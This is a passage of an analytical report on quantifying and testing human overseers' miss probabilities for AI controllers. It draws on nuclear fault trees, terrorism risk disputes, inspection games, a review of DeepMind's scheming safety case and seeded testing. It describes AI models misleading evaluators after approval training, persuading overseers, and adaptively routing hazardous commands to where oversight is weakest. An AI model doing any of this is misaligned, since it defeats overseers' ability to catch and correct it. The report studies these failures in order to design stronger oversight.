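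Even if the critique is right, the evaluators accepted more wrong outputs after the training, and similar training could have a similar effect on a plant's overseers. But it is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such a model, so an engineer should not add 24 percentage points to an overseer's miss probability based on this experiment.

The two studies together suggest that approval training is most dangerous when the controller and the overseer rely on the same faulty data. If both use the same stuck pressure transmitter, for example, the overseer will probably approve a hazardous command, and training will reward that command as if it were safe.

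Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in commercial systems, where developers trained models on feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. A plant that retrained its controller on its own overseers' daily decisions would be closer to that case.

The obvious remedy is to reward the controller for results that someone has checked. Wen and colleagues also trained models against the correct answers, and people accepted those models' wrong outputs far less often. A plant could score commands by what happened in the vessel afterwards, or by expert review with independent instruments. Real accidents are too rare to provide much of this feedback, so most would have to come from simulations and reviews, which could miss the same inconspicuous hazards as the overseer.

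### Persuasion

An AI system that can discuss its commands with the overseer could argue for them as well as make them look routine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current AI models are compared with people. The researchers, several from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

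In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion 4.7 points more than a neutral conversation. The AI models moved it 8.2 points more than those recruits, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

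Next, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. It still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information an AI model can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI model to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

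These experiments don't provide a miss probability for an overseer. The participants were reconsidering political opinions or deciding whether to donate. They had no hazard to find, no instruments to consult and no responsibility for an accident. The AI models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure what they can do when asked, not whether a controller would try to win approval for a dangerous command. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but their experiments did not test this.

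The result on length and speed suggests a test in which overseers judge the same hazardous commands with long explanations, short ones or none, and the designer compares their miss probabilities. Short explanations would not necessarily be safer. Even with the limits, the AI model was as persuasive as a coached debater, and a shorter message might leave out the one reading that would reveal the hazard.

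### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism had already argued about how to estimate the behaviour of an opponent who reacts to safeguards. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of biological attacks, using methods developed for nuclear reactors. Experts supplied the probabilities at each of the 17 stages of its event tree, including the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target or a particular agent from a list of 28 pathogens and toxins. The assessment treated these choices as random events, like the failure of a pump.

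In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the 2006 assessment of biological threats by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the committee's report, objects that fixed probabilities are unsuitable for modelling people who can watch a country's defences and respond. In the DHS model, the probability that terrorists would choose a pathogen would stay the same even if scientists discovered that it was far deadlier than they had thought. The committee wanted analysts to work out the probabilities of attackers' decisions from the attackers' aims and options, instead of asking experts for those probabilities at the start.

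The controller calculation has the same weakness. The split between conspicuous commands (0.9) and inconspicuous ones (0.1) is an input, and nothing in the fault tree adjusts it when the overseer or the training changes.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management* proposes several alternatives. In one, a three-step model, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. Another is red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win.

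The committee concluded that DHS should not base decisions on its assessment until it had corrected the faults. These included fixed probabilities, unnecessary complexity, a lack of documentation and mistakes in the mathematics.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the DHS approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They calculated risk as the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from an earthquake or a reactor fault. Intelligence agencies study terrorists' motives and capabilities, and experts can use that knowledge in their estimates.

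Brown and Cox (2011) answered with a series of invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, where defences may be strong, and the bottom two, which may be too difficult. The attacker is then certain to attempt the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to choose.

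An attacker can also defeat an estimate without seeing it. In another example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for only one of the plans, or to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker uses. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to succeed, and would recommend defending only against B.

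But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and otherwise the attacker switches to plan A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences saves 576,000:

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The probabilities of success were correct from the defender's point of view, but it was a mistake to treat the attacker's choice as fixed, because it depended on something the attacker could still learn.

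Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, which suggests that the defender should concentrate on A. Unknown to the defender, elite teams carried out nearly all of the type A attacks and ordinary teams nearly all of the type B attacks. Both kinds of team are roughly twice as likely to succeed with type B as with type A. If stronger defences against A push the attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed. The change of software showed that a plant's records of missed commands have the same limitation.

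Ezell and Collins replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples could not show that the alternatives would work at a realistic scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts cannot consider information that only the attacker has. They added that even one small counterexample disproves a general claim.

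Brown and Cox are right that an opponent who reacts to safeguards differs from an earthquake, and that a probability based on past behaviour can fail for that reason alone. But a counterexample to one method does not validate another, so the question about scale was fair. Their own work also shows that a fixed estimate is good enough when the attacker's research could change the odds of success only slightly. Plan B would then remain the attacker's better choice, and the conventional recommendation to defend against it would be correct.

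Unlike a government facing terrorists, a plant owns the controller that might adapt, so it can stop retraining the controller, withhold the overseer's decisions and working hours from it, and test each new version before use. These measures limit how the controller could adapt, and may justify using its past behaviour to predict its future behaviour. If the controller can still learn from its overseers, the plant needs a calculation that does not assume the controller will keep behaving as it has.

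### A bound instead of an average

Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Applied to the controller, this means considering each way in which it might respond to its overseer and designing for the most harmful:

worst-case harm = the largest value of (hazardous commands per year × probability that all safeguards fail), over all the responses considered

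A small inspection game shows how this changes the overseer's job. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited time chooses what to examine while an opponent chooses where to break the rules. Here the controller runs a north tank and a south tank, and each hour the overseer has time to examine commands closely for only one of them. The overseer misses 5% of hazardous commands for the examined tank and 55% for the other. In the past, 90% of hazardous commands were for the north tank.

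| Overseer's choice each hour | Miss probability, north tank | Miss probability, south tank | Average with the past mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the north tank | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| North tank 70% of the time, at random | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Either tank, by the toss of a coin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the past mix continues, the overseer does best by always examining the north tank, which just meets the budget of 0.1. But if the hazardous commands move to the south tank, the miss probability under this strategy rises to 0.55. Choosing the tank by coin toss keeps it at 0.30 wherever the hazardous commands go. No strategy guarantees a lower figure, since favouring one tank raises the miss probability for the other above 0.30.

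The guarantee still holds if everyone knows about the coin, but the overseer must keep the result of each toss from the controller. With access to the results, the controller could wait for the hours when the overseer was looking at the other tank, and the miss probability would return to 0.55.

The worst case can matter even if the controller has no model of the overseer. Suppose engineers train the controller on approvals while the overseer always watches the north tank. Hazardous commands for the south tank will earn more reward because the overseer approves more of them, so training could gradually move hazards there.

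If the controller does not adapt, using the coin to get this guarantee raises the miss probability from 0.10 to 0.30. The calculated harm rises to three times the target, and the plant would have to make up the difference elsewhere or give the overseer enough time to examine both tanks.

A manager might prefer to weigh the two possibilities by how likely they are. If the controller will either continue as before or send every hazardous command to the unexamined tank, always watching the north tank gives a lower expected miss probability as long as the chance of adaptation is below 44%. But the manager would have to estimate how likely the controller is to adapt, and Brown and Cox doubt anyone can supply that kind of number. The 70% strategy gives up some protection in the worst case for better performance if the controller doesn't adapt.

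The National Academies committee acknowledged that its three-step model was very conservative, but regarded preparing for the worst attack as good management. It also noted that if terrorists had a goal other than causing the most damage, the defender would do better than the model predicted. Similarly, a controller with no tendency to exploit its overseer would cause less harm than the bound allows. A plant that prepares for the worst case may therefore spend money guarding against an unlikely response when that money would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

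The result also depends on which responses the engineers consider. If they leave out one that the controller can make, the calculated bound may be too low. If they include every imaginable response, the worst case may be a command that the overseer always misses, in which case the overseer earns no credit. Anyone making a safety case for an AI system on this basis would have to justify the choice of responses.

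The list has to cover the interlock too. In the earlier example, the interlock let through 6.4% of subtle commands and the overseer missed 30%. If every hazardous command became subtle, the chance that both failed would be 0.064 × 0.3, or about 0.019. An engineer who used the overseer's worst-case miss rate but kept the interlock's average PFD of 0.01 would calculate only 0.003.

Finally, the number of hazardous commands could rise, and no miss probability can limit harm if the controller can keep trying. One solution is to take it out of service the first time the overseer catches a hazardous command. If each attempt has the same miss probability m, independently of the others, the expected number of hazardous commands that get past the overseer before the first catch is at most:

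m ÷ (1 − m)

This is 0.43 when m is 0.30 and 1.22 when m is 0.55. The formula comes from the same series that the National Academies committee used to correct the DHS calculation for repeated attacks. For attackers who evade capture 90% of the time and have already succeeded once, the DHS formula gave an average of 1.25 attacks in total, but the correct average is 10.

The limit holds only if the controller stays out of service. Most plants would want to repair and restart it, and each restart would allow another series of attempts. If the engineers repaired only the fault the overseer noticed, the commands in the next series would probably be harder to catch.

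## How do safety cases for AI count human oversight?

A plant that counted on its overseer to stop an adaptive controller would have to justify doing so in a safety case. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. One that Google DeepMind published in 2025 relies on human oversight but sets no limit on how often that oversight may fail.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for AI with that tradition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them and has published outlines of possible arguments. Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work tries to justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, testing is one step among many,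 and an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Human oversight also depends on early decisions, because a designer who plans for an overseer from the start can provide more time or better instruments, while someone who writes the safety case after development has to accept the oversight that already exists.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues wrote it about the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They did not try to prove that the model's goals were acceptable. They argued that it could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* analyses the argument, which has four main steps:

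1. Ordinary company oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.
2. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people. It would also need basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its deployment and being able to use them.
3. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

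Human overseers matter mainly in the first step, where the argument doesn't assign them a miss probability and uses them only to determine how stealthy a model must be to get past them. For any model below that level, oversight is treated as if it always worked. The FAA's rule for crew actions is similar, but manufacturers must verify the action first. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise about oversight. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the assertion that oversight of employees has worked historically.

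Real overseers are unlikely to catch everything below some level of stealth. Suppose they miss 1% of the attempts of a mediocre saboteur. An employee who tries once has a 1% chance of success. If 100 copies of an equally mediocre model each try once, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Shutting down every copy after the first catch would reduce this risk, but only if the shutdown came before the other attempts took effect.

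DeepMind's researchers recognised part of this problem and listed several objections to their own case. One was that AI agents may need less stealth than people because they may act faster and have more opportunities to cause harm. The researchers also acknowledged that a company might oversee AI less strictly than it oversees employees, because of the volume of AI-written code or the cost of reviewing it. They still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the following four months, a period that ended long ago.

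### The external review

Six reviewers examined the case and published their findings in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. They first read the case and noted their doubts separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then applied Assurance 2.0, a method for breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and looking for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step. To counter the authors' likely bias towards their own conclusion, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe.

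The reviewers had to fill in a lot of missing information. The paper did not define severe harm, so they set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew up their own model of the deployed system, with eleven components that included memory, access to tools, safety monitors and a human reviewer. DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself.

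To challenge the premise about oversight, the reviewers looked for severe harm that had occurred without stealth. In two cases, ordinary controls had let a harmful change through. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, faulty code deployed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

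These examples are limited evidence, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's paragraph on employees concerned sabotage. Accidents are still relevant because an overseer has to stop a harmful change whether or not anyone intended it. If a company's controls let through a mistake that nobody tried to disguise, they might also let through the same change from a saboteur.

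The reviewers briefly mention a better example. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions from its controls. DeepMind could reply that the trader was one of the few people with exceptional stealth, and the paper does not define that level precisely enough to settle the point.

None of these cases provides a miss probability, because nobody has counted the harmful changes that the same controls stopped. They show only that the probability is above zero.

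The review also develops a "counter-case" against relying on human oversight. Part of it concerns missing details, such as who approves the model's work, how quickly they can intervene and who can shut the model down. The rest concerns how AI systems differ from employees. Copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so they may all fail in the same way. They can also produce more work than people can review, and companies have a financial incentive to relax the checks. If AI systems help write the monitors and logs that people use to oversee AI, a flaw in those systems could cause both the AI and its oversight to fail.

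The counter-case also draws on a DeepMind experiment in which AI models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Of the DeepMind results the review cites, this comes closest to a measured miss probability, and even the lower figure is three and a half times the controller overseer's budget of 0.1. The reviewers caution that the result may reflect persuasion or time pressure more than stealth. That caveat matters much less for a claim about oversight than for one about the model's stealth, because a miss does the same harm whatever caused it. A greater limitation is that influencing a decision in an experiment differs from getting harmful code past a company's engineers.

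The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind wrote the case to justify deploying the model or as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. If it was research, the missing details are easier to excuse. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument openly and releasing its tests. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the review includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms.

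### Multiplying human and AI failures

Other publications do quantify the human's performance. Radpour's laboratory calculations, for example, pair a researcher who spots 80% of hazards with a weaker AI assistant that spots 60%, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

This figure again assumes that the researcher and the assistant miss hazards independently. If half the hazards were hard for both, the researcher might miss 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the assistant 15% and 65%. Together they would then miss about 12% of all hazards.

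The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and remains as careful as before. Radpour discusses both problems but leaves them out of the calculation. The table includes them but still treats the misses as independent.

| Researcher's own miss rate | Correct warnings acted on | Hazards the pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 8% |
| 20% | Half | 14% |
| 30% | All | 12% |
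| 30% | Half | 21% |

Either change alone reduces the benefit of the assistant. With both, the pair does slightly worse than the researcher did alone.

Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI decision support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence than the multiplication because it measures doctors and AI working together, so the result already reflects any overlap in their errors and any good advice the doctors ignored. But it applies only to those doctors and that tool, so a laboratory would need its own measurement.

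*Nuclear Safety*, a web page on applying nuclear risk analysis to AI, contains a fault tree for harmful code reaching production, where real users would run it. According to *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen was the main author of the documentation, with substantial help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and its numbers are "illustrative, not validated". The tree has a target of less than one failure in a million per year and three routes to failure:

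- **Passing every check:** The code gets past code review, automated analysis and tests, which each fail with probability 0.01. A person then approves it, with a miss probability of 0.1.
- **Scheming:** The AI system that coordinates the work schemes (0.001), defeats the redundant checks (0.01) and evades monitoring (0.01).
- **Malicious override:** A person overrides the controls (0.01) and has malicious intent (0.0001).

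The next table shows the tree recalculated for different approvers. One column uses 0.95, the estimated miss probability of people placed behind Anthropic's classifier. Results are in chances per million.

| Route | Approver misses 0.1 (published) | Approver misses 0.95 | Perfect approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Scheming | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Malicious override | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
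| Total | 1.20 | 2.05 | 1.10 |

The published total exceeds the target by 20%. Even a perfect approver would not bring the total below one in a million, so no failure budget for the approver could make the design acceptable.

With a miss probability of 0.95, the total is about twice the target, and the approver prevents only about 2% of failures. The page recommends focusing on human error, its label for the override route, because that route contributes 83% of the published total. In the recalculated tree, it contributes 49% and code that passes every check contributes 46%, so improving the automated checks would be almost as urgent. The 0.95 figure comes from a different task, so the recalculation tests how sensitive the tree is to the miss probability and does not estimate how real approvers would perform.

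The tree has more serious problems than its choice of 0.1. It multiplies probabilities for a single piece of code but gives the result per year, without stating how many harmful changes arrive in a year. If ten arrived, the "passing every check" route would use up the whole target even with the published figure for the approver.

The tree also assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose that one harmful change in 10,000 comes from a misunderstanding built into the code review, the analysis and the tests. All three would pass it, and an approver who misses one in ten would let through one harmful change in 100,000, a hundred times the published figure for this route. Raising the approver's miss rate from its published value to 95% would alone increase the published figure less than tenfold.

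The override route has a similar weakness. If 0.01 is how often staff in general override the controls, multiplying by it is valid only if a malicious person overrides them no more often than anyone else. A malicious person would probably override them at every opportunity, which would bring the route's probability close to 0.0001, a hundred times the target for the whole system.

### Human reliability with an AI adviser

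Safety engineers could try to estimate the overseer's error rate with human reliability analysis (HRA), which they already use for nuclear operators. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that most modern HRA methods can still apply when an operator works with AI, because they start from the person's role rather than the technology. Researchers at the Halden project, where Bye works, have tested HRA predictions against real crews, but Bye gives no human error probabilities for people working with AI.

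SPAR-H can illustrate such an estimate. With some spare time, the controller's overseer had a corrected diagnosis HEP of 0.039. Suppose the plant adds an AI adviser that labels each command safe or hazardous. An analyst might treat correct advice as a good display, which halves the nominal rate, and wrong advice as a misleading instrument, which multiplies it by 50. The overseer's corrected HEP would then be 0.020 when the adviser was right and 0.67 when it was wrong.

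Bye mentions 94% as the kind of accuracy that AI engineers may quote, and contrasts it with the far lower failure rates that nuclear process control requires. If the adviser correctly labelled 94% of hazardous commands, the overseer's HEP would be:

0.94 × 0.020 + 0.06 × 0.67 ≈ 0.059

The overseer would do better without the adviser. The adviser would reduce the human error probability (HEP) only if it were right about at least 97% of hazardous commands. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of its usefulness, since an adviser that labelled every command safe would be right nearly all the time if hazards were rare. However, SPAR-H's developers chose these multipliers for instruments, and nobody has shown that they fit AI advice.

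Bye suspects that AI may not create failure modes for operators beyond those that automation already creates. This is plausible if an AI adviser behaves like a fallible instrument. It is less convincing if the adviser has learned from operators' approvals which wrong answers they tend to accept, because an analyst who studied only the operator's role would not see that change in the adviser.

Bye is more worried about whether people can still intervene after long periods of only monitoring, and asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" One suggestion, which Bye calls a wild idea, is for an AI adviser to mix bad advice with good at random so that operators have to keep thinking. This resembles inserting known hazards into ordinary work, but a plant would have to ensure that nobody could carry out the bad advice.

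### What regulators ask for

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned a study of how its industry could justify using AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes three claims that a safety argument could make. Each would give the overseer a different role:

- **The plant can tolerate the AI's failures.** The overseer needs no credit, so the calculation can use a miss probability of 1.
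- **Other safeguards prevent the AI's failures from causing harm.** If a person is one of these safeguards, that person needs a failure budget.
- **The AI can cause harm but prevents greater harm.** The overseer's miss probability affects one side of the comparison.

An engineer could support the claim of tolerance by limiting how far a valve can open, so that no output from the AI could cause an accident. Adelard would not accept this as a full justification, because a random number generator connected to the same valve would be equally safe. The engineer would also need to show that the AI was better than a conventional controller.

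A claim that relies on other safeguards may place a heavy burden on the overseer. Engineers tend to choose AI for tasks they cannot specify completely. A conventional program that could always check the AI's answer could usually do the job itself, making the AI unnecessary. Adelard therefore expects that an automatic monitor that detects a problem will probably hand control to a person. That person would receive the cases that conventional software could not handle, possibly with little warning.

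Some of the usual ways to help an overseer are also weak. Adelard considers explanations appropriate only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and judges that current "explainable" AI falls short of this. A monitor for a fully autonomous system may be unable to tell whether a planned series of actions is safe. It could then respond only after the system had entered an unsafe state, leaving the overseer less time to act. Adelard expects such systems to be limited to uses with no safety significance, or to places where physical barriers keep their behaviour within safe bounds.

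Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. In July 2026, an amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on the probability that a human overseer will miss a failure. Its closest approach to a numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A provider could satisfy this rule without showing how reliable the two people were or whether they tended to make the same errors. Bye raises the wider question of what "human oversight" in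 the Act requires and how anyone would know that a system had met it.

### Numbers or argument?

The external reviewers criticised DeepMind's case for having no quantitative target for reducing risk, arguing that without one nobody can tell how good the evidence has to be. Yet they declined to publish numerical scores for the strength of DeepMind's evidence, because the scores would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. These positions are compatible. Before collecting any data, a developer can set a target by deciding how much harm to tolerate. Scoring the evidence requires an estimate, and a poor estimate can look more precise than it is.

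The case for a number is clearest when we try to write one for DeepMind's argument. The argument claims that the model is safe even if it is misaligned, so it cannot take credit for the chance that the model is well behaved. Suppose Google would tolerate severe harm once in 10,000 years, a misaligned model would attempt one dangerous action a month, and technical controls would stop 99% of those attempts. The overseers' failure budget would be:

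0.0001 ÷ (12 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0008

HSE's best figure for a human operator is 0.01, about 12 times this budget. The inputs are all invented, and different ones could give an achievable budget. But a developer who used real inputs would find out whether the safety case could rely this heavily on ordinary review. If it could not, the developer could strengthen the technical controls or give the model fewer dangerous permissions. The claim that oversight is sufficient implies a similar requirement, but not in a form that anyone can check.

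Using numbers in a safety case also carries risks. The reviewers argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves establish the very low failure probabilities that safety-critical systems need, on the order of 10⁻⁹. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. This could happen with a fault tree based on plausible guesses as easily as with a written argument. Feakins and colleagues also discuss Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

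Some of the most important questions have no numerical answer. Before anyone multiplies the overseers' 0.0008 by the controls' 0.01, the developer has to explain why the two would not fail together. That explanation depends on facts such as whether the model helped write the controls and whether reviewers see information that the model did not produce. The teaching fault tree skips this step, and its errors from assuming independence could be far larger than its error about the approver.

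The best safety case would therefore state the overseer's failure budget, argue that the overseer's misses are independent of other failures, and give evidence that the overseer can meet the budget. If the developer has no such evidence, the case should set the overseer's miss probability to 1 and still meet its target. ONR's objection to nuclear licensees who assume total human failure would apply here too, because the developer would still have a duty to make oversight as good as is reasonably practicable.

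## How can an overseer's failure probability be measured and kept valid?

The controller in the running example issues about one hazardous command a year. Using only real hazards, the plant would need about 30 years of records to check whether its overseer met a budget of 0.1, and the controller and the overseer would both have changed by then. The overseer's approval log would not help either because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a record of approvals looks the same whether a reviewer examined each item or approved it without looking.

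Seeded testing is a quicker method. Testers insert known hazards into live work and count how many the overseer stops. At the plant, they could show the overseer a hazardous command that the controller had not issued and could not execute, much as Anthropic did when it swapped the text of permission requests.

### Airport screening

Many airports test their security staff with threat image projection (TIP). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the X-ray again without the fake item. If it had not, staff inspect the bag further. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to the psychologist Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people monitoring radar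 and for industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

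k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, took an average of 125 tests per screener. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and ideally reliability should be above 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 tests and reaching 0.9 took 481, while the average screener saw 345 in half a year.

The airport needed more tests over time because hit rates rose and the differences between screeners shrank. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stock images. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

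The study also compared TIP scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests, so TIP does measure a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than in TIP, where the hit rate had reached about 90% by the later part of the study. An airport that relied on TIP would then have estimated the miss probability at about 0.1, while the miss rate in the covert tests over the whole period was 0.21.

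The figure from covert tests also depends on what the testers hid. The odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the most difficult tests as in the easiest, and about half as high for a knife as for a gun.

Several features of TIP can make its scores misleading:

- **Unrealistic images:** Screeners at one international airport thought that about a third of the TIP images looked unrealistic, which can make them too easy to spot.
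- **No false-alarm rate:** The system in the study did not record how often screeners wrongly flagged harmless bags, so a screener could score better simply by flagging more of them.
- **False reassurance:** When the system reports that it added nothing, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.
- **More frequent targets:** TIP makes threats less rare, which probably helps screeners find real ones. A hit rate measured with TIP running may not hold after the airport switches it off.

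*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends that airports pool results over time, use a large, representative library of threats, and allow for the difficulty of each item, the angle of view and the clutter in the bag. Threat image projection data can also show when performance falls. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of such data in which detection began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high.

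### How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose the overseer stops all of n seeded hazards. If the true miss probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss probability is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each test takes the overseer 20 minutes.

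| Claimed miss probability | Tests needed, with no misses | Overseer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 30 | 10 hours |
| 0.01 | About 300 | 100 hours |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | 1,000 hours |

A plant can therefore check the controller overseer's budget of 0.1 in a few weeks. Checking HSE's best case of 0.01 is a major project. Checking the budget of about 0.0008 calculated for DeepMind's overseers would take about 3,750 tests, and checking the lower limit of 0.00001 used in nuclear analyses would take 300,000.

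Misses increase the number of tests required. A claim of 0.1 needs 46 tests if the overseer misses one hazard and 61 if the overseer misses two. A short series of tests also fails many good overseers. An overseer with a true miss probability of 0.05 has only a 23% chance of completing 29 tests without a miss. In a series of 200 tests, up to 12 misses would still support a claim of 0.1, and the same overseer would pass about four times in five.

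A plant should fix the number of tests in advance and count every series, because repeating a series gives an overseer more chances to pass by luck. An overseer with a true miss probability of 0.1 has about a 5% chance of passing a series of 29 tests, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten such series.

### The same few people

Testing the same people repeatedly provides less evidence than the rule suggests. Suppose a company has ten overseers. Nine never miss a hazard and the tenth always does, so the average miss probability is 0.1. If the company picks three at random and tests each 100 times, it has a 70% chance of leaving out the tenth and seeing no misses in 300 tests. The rule would then support a claim of 0.01, a tenth of the true average.

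Statisticians estimate how much information such tests contain by using the correlation between results from the same person:

effective number of tests = total tests ÷ (1 + (tests per person − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 tests count as only about 28 independent tests, which support a claimed failure probability no lower than about 0.11. Testing the three people 1,000 times each would raise the effective number only to about 30, so the company would learn more by testing the other seven. The formula is only approximate for so few people. A series with no misses also gives no information about the correlation, so the analyst has to assume a value or take one from elsewhere.

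The right calculation depends on what the company wants to claim. If it employs only these three overseers and the claim covers nobody else, 100 tests without a miss put an upper bound of about 0.03 on each person's miss probability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. It does not count repeated runs of one case as new cases, and it keeps cases from the same patient or customer together in the analysis.

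### Testing the person and the machine together

Seeded hazards can also test the whole chain of safeguards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies where AI monitors check the work of AI agents and refer suspicious items to people. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all the agents' activity. They would measure the share that neither the monitors nor the people caught.

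Testing the safeguards together measures their joint failure probability directly, without assuming that they fail independently. It also counts flaws in work that no monitor examined. However, it takes many tests, because the joint probability should be much smaller than either safeguard's own. In the controller example, the interlock and the overseer may both fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and showing this would take about 3,000 tests.

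The same proposal calls for timing each stage, from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. The controller's overseer has 21 minutes, so a correct decision made after that should count as a miss.

### The coincident-failure ratio

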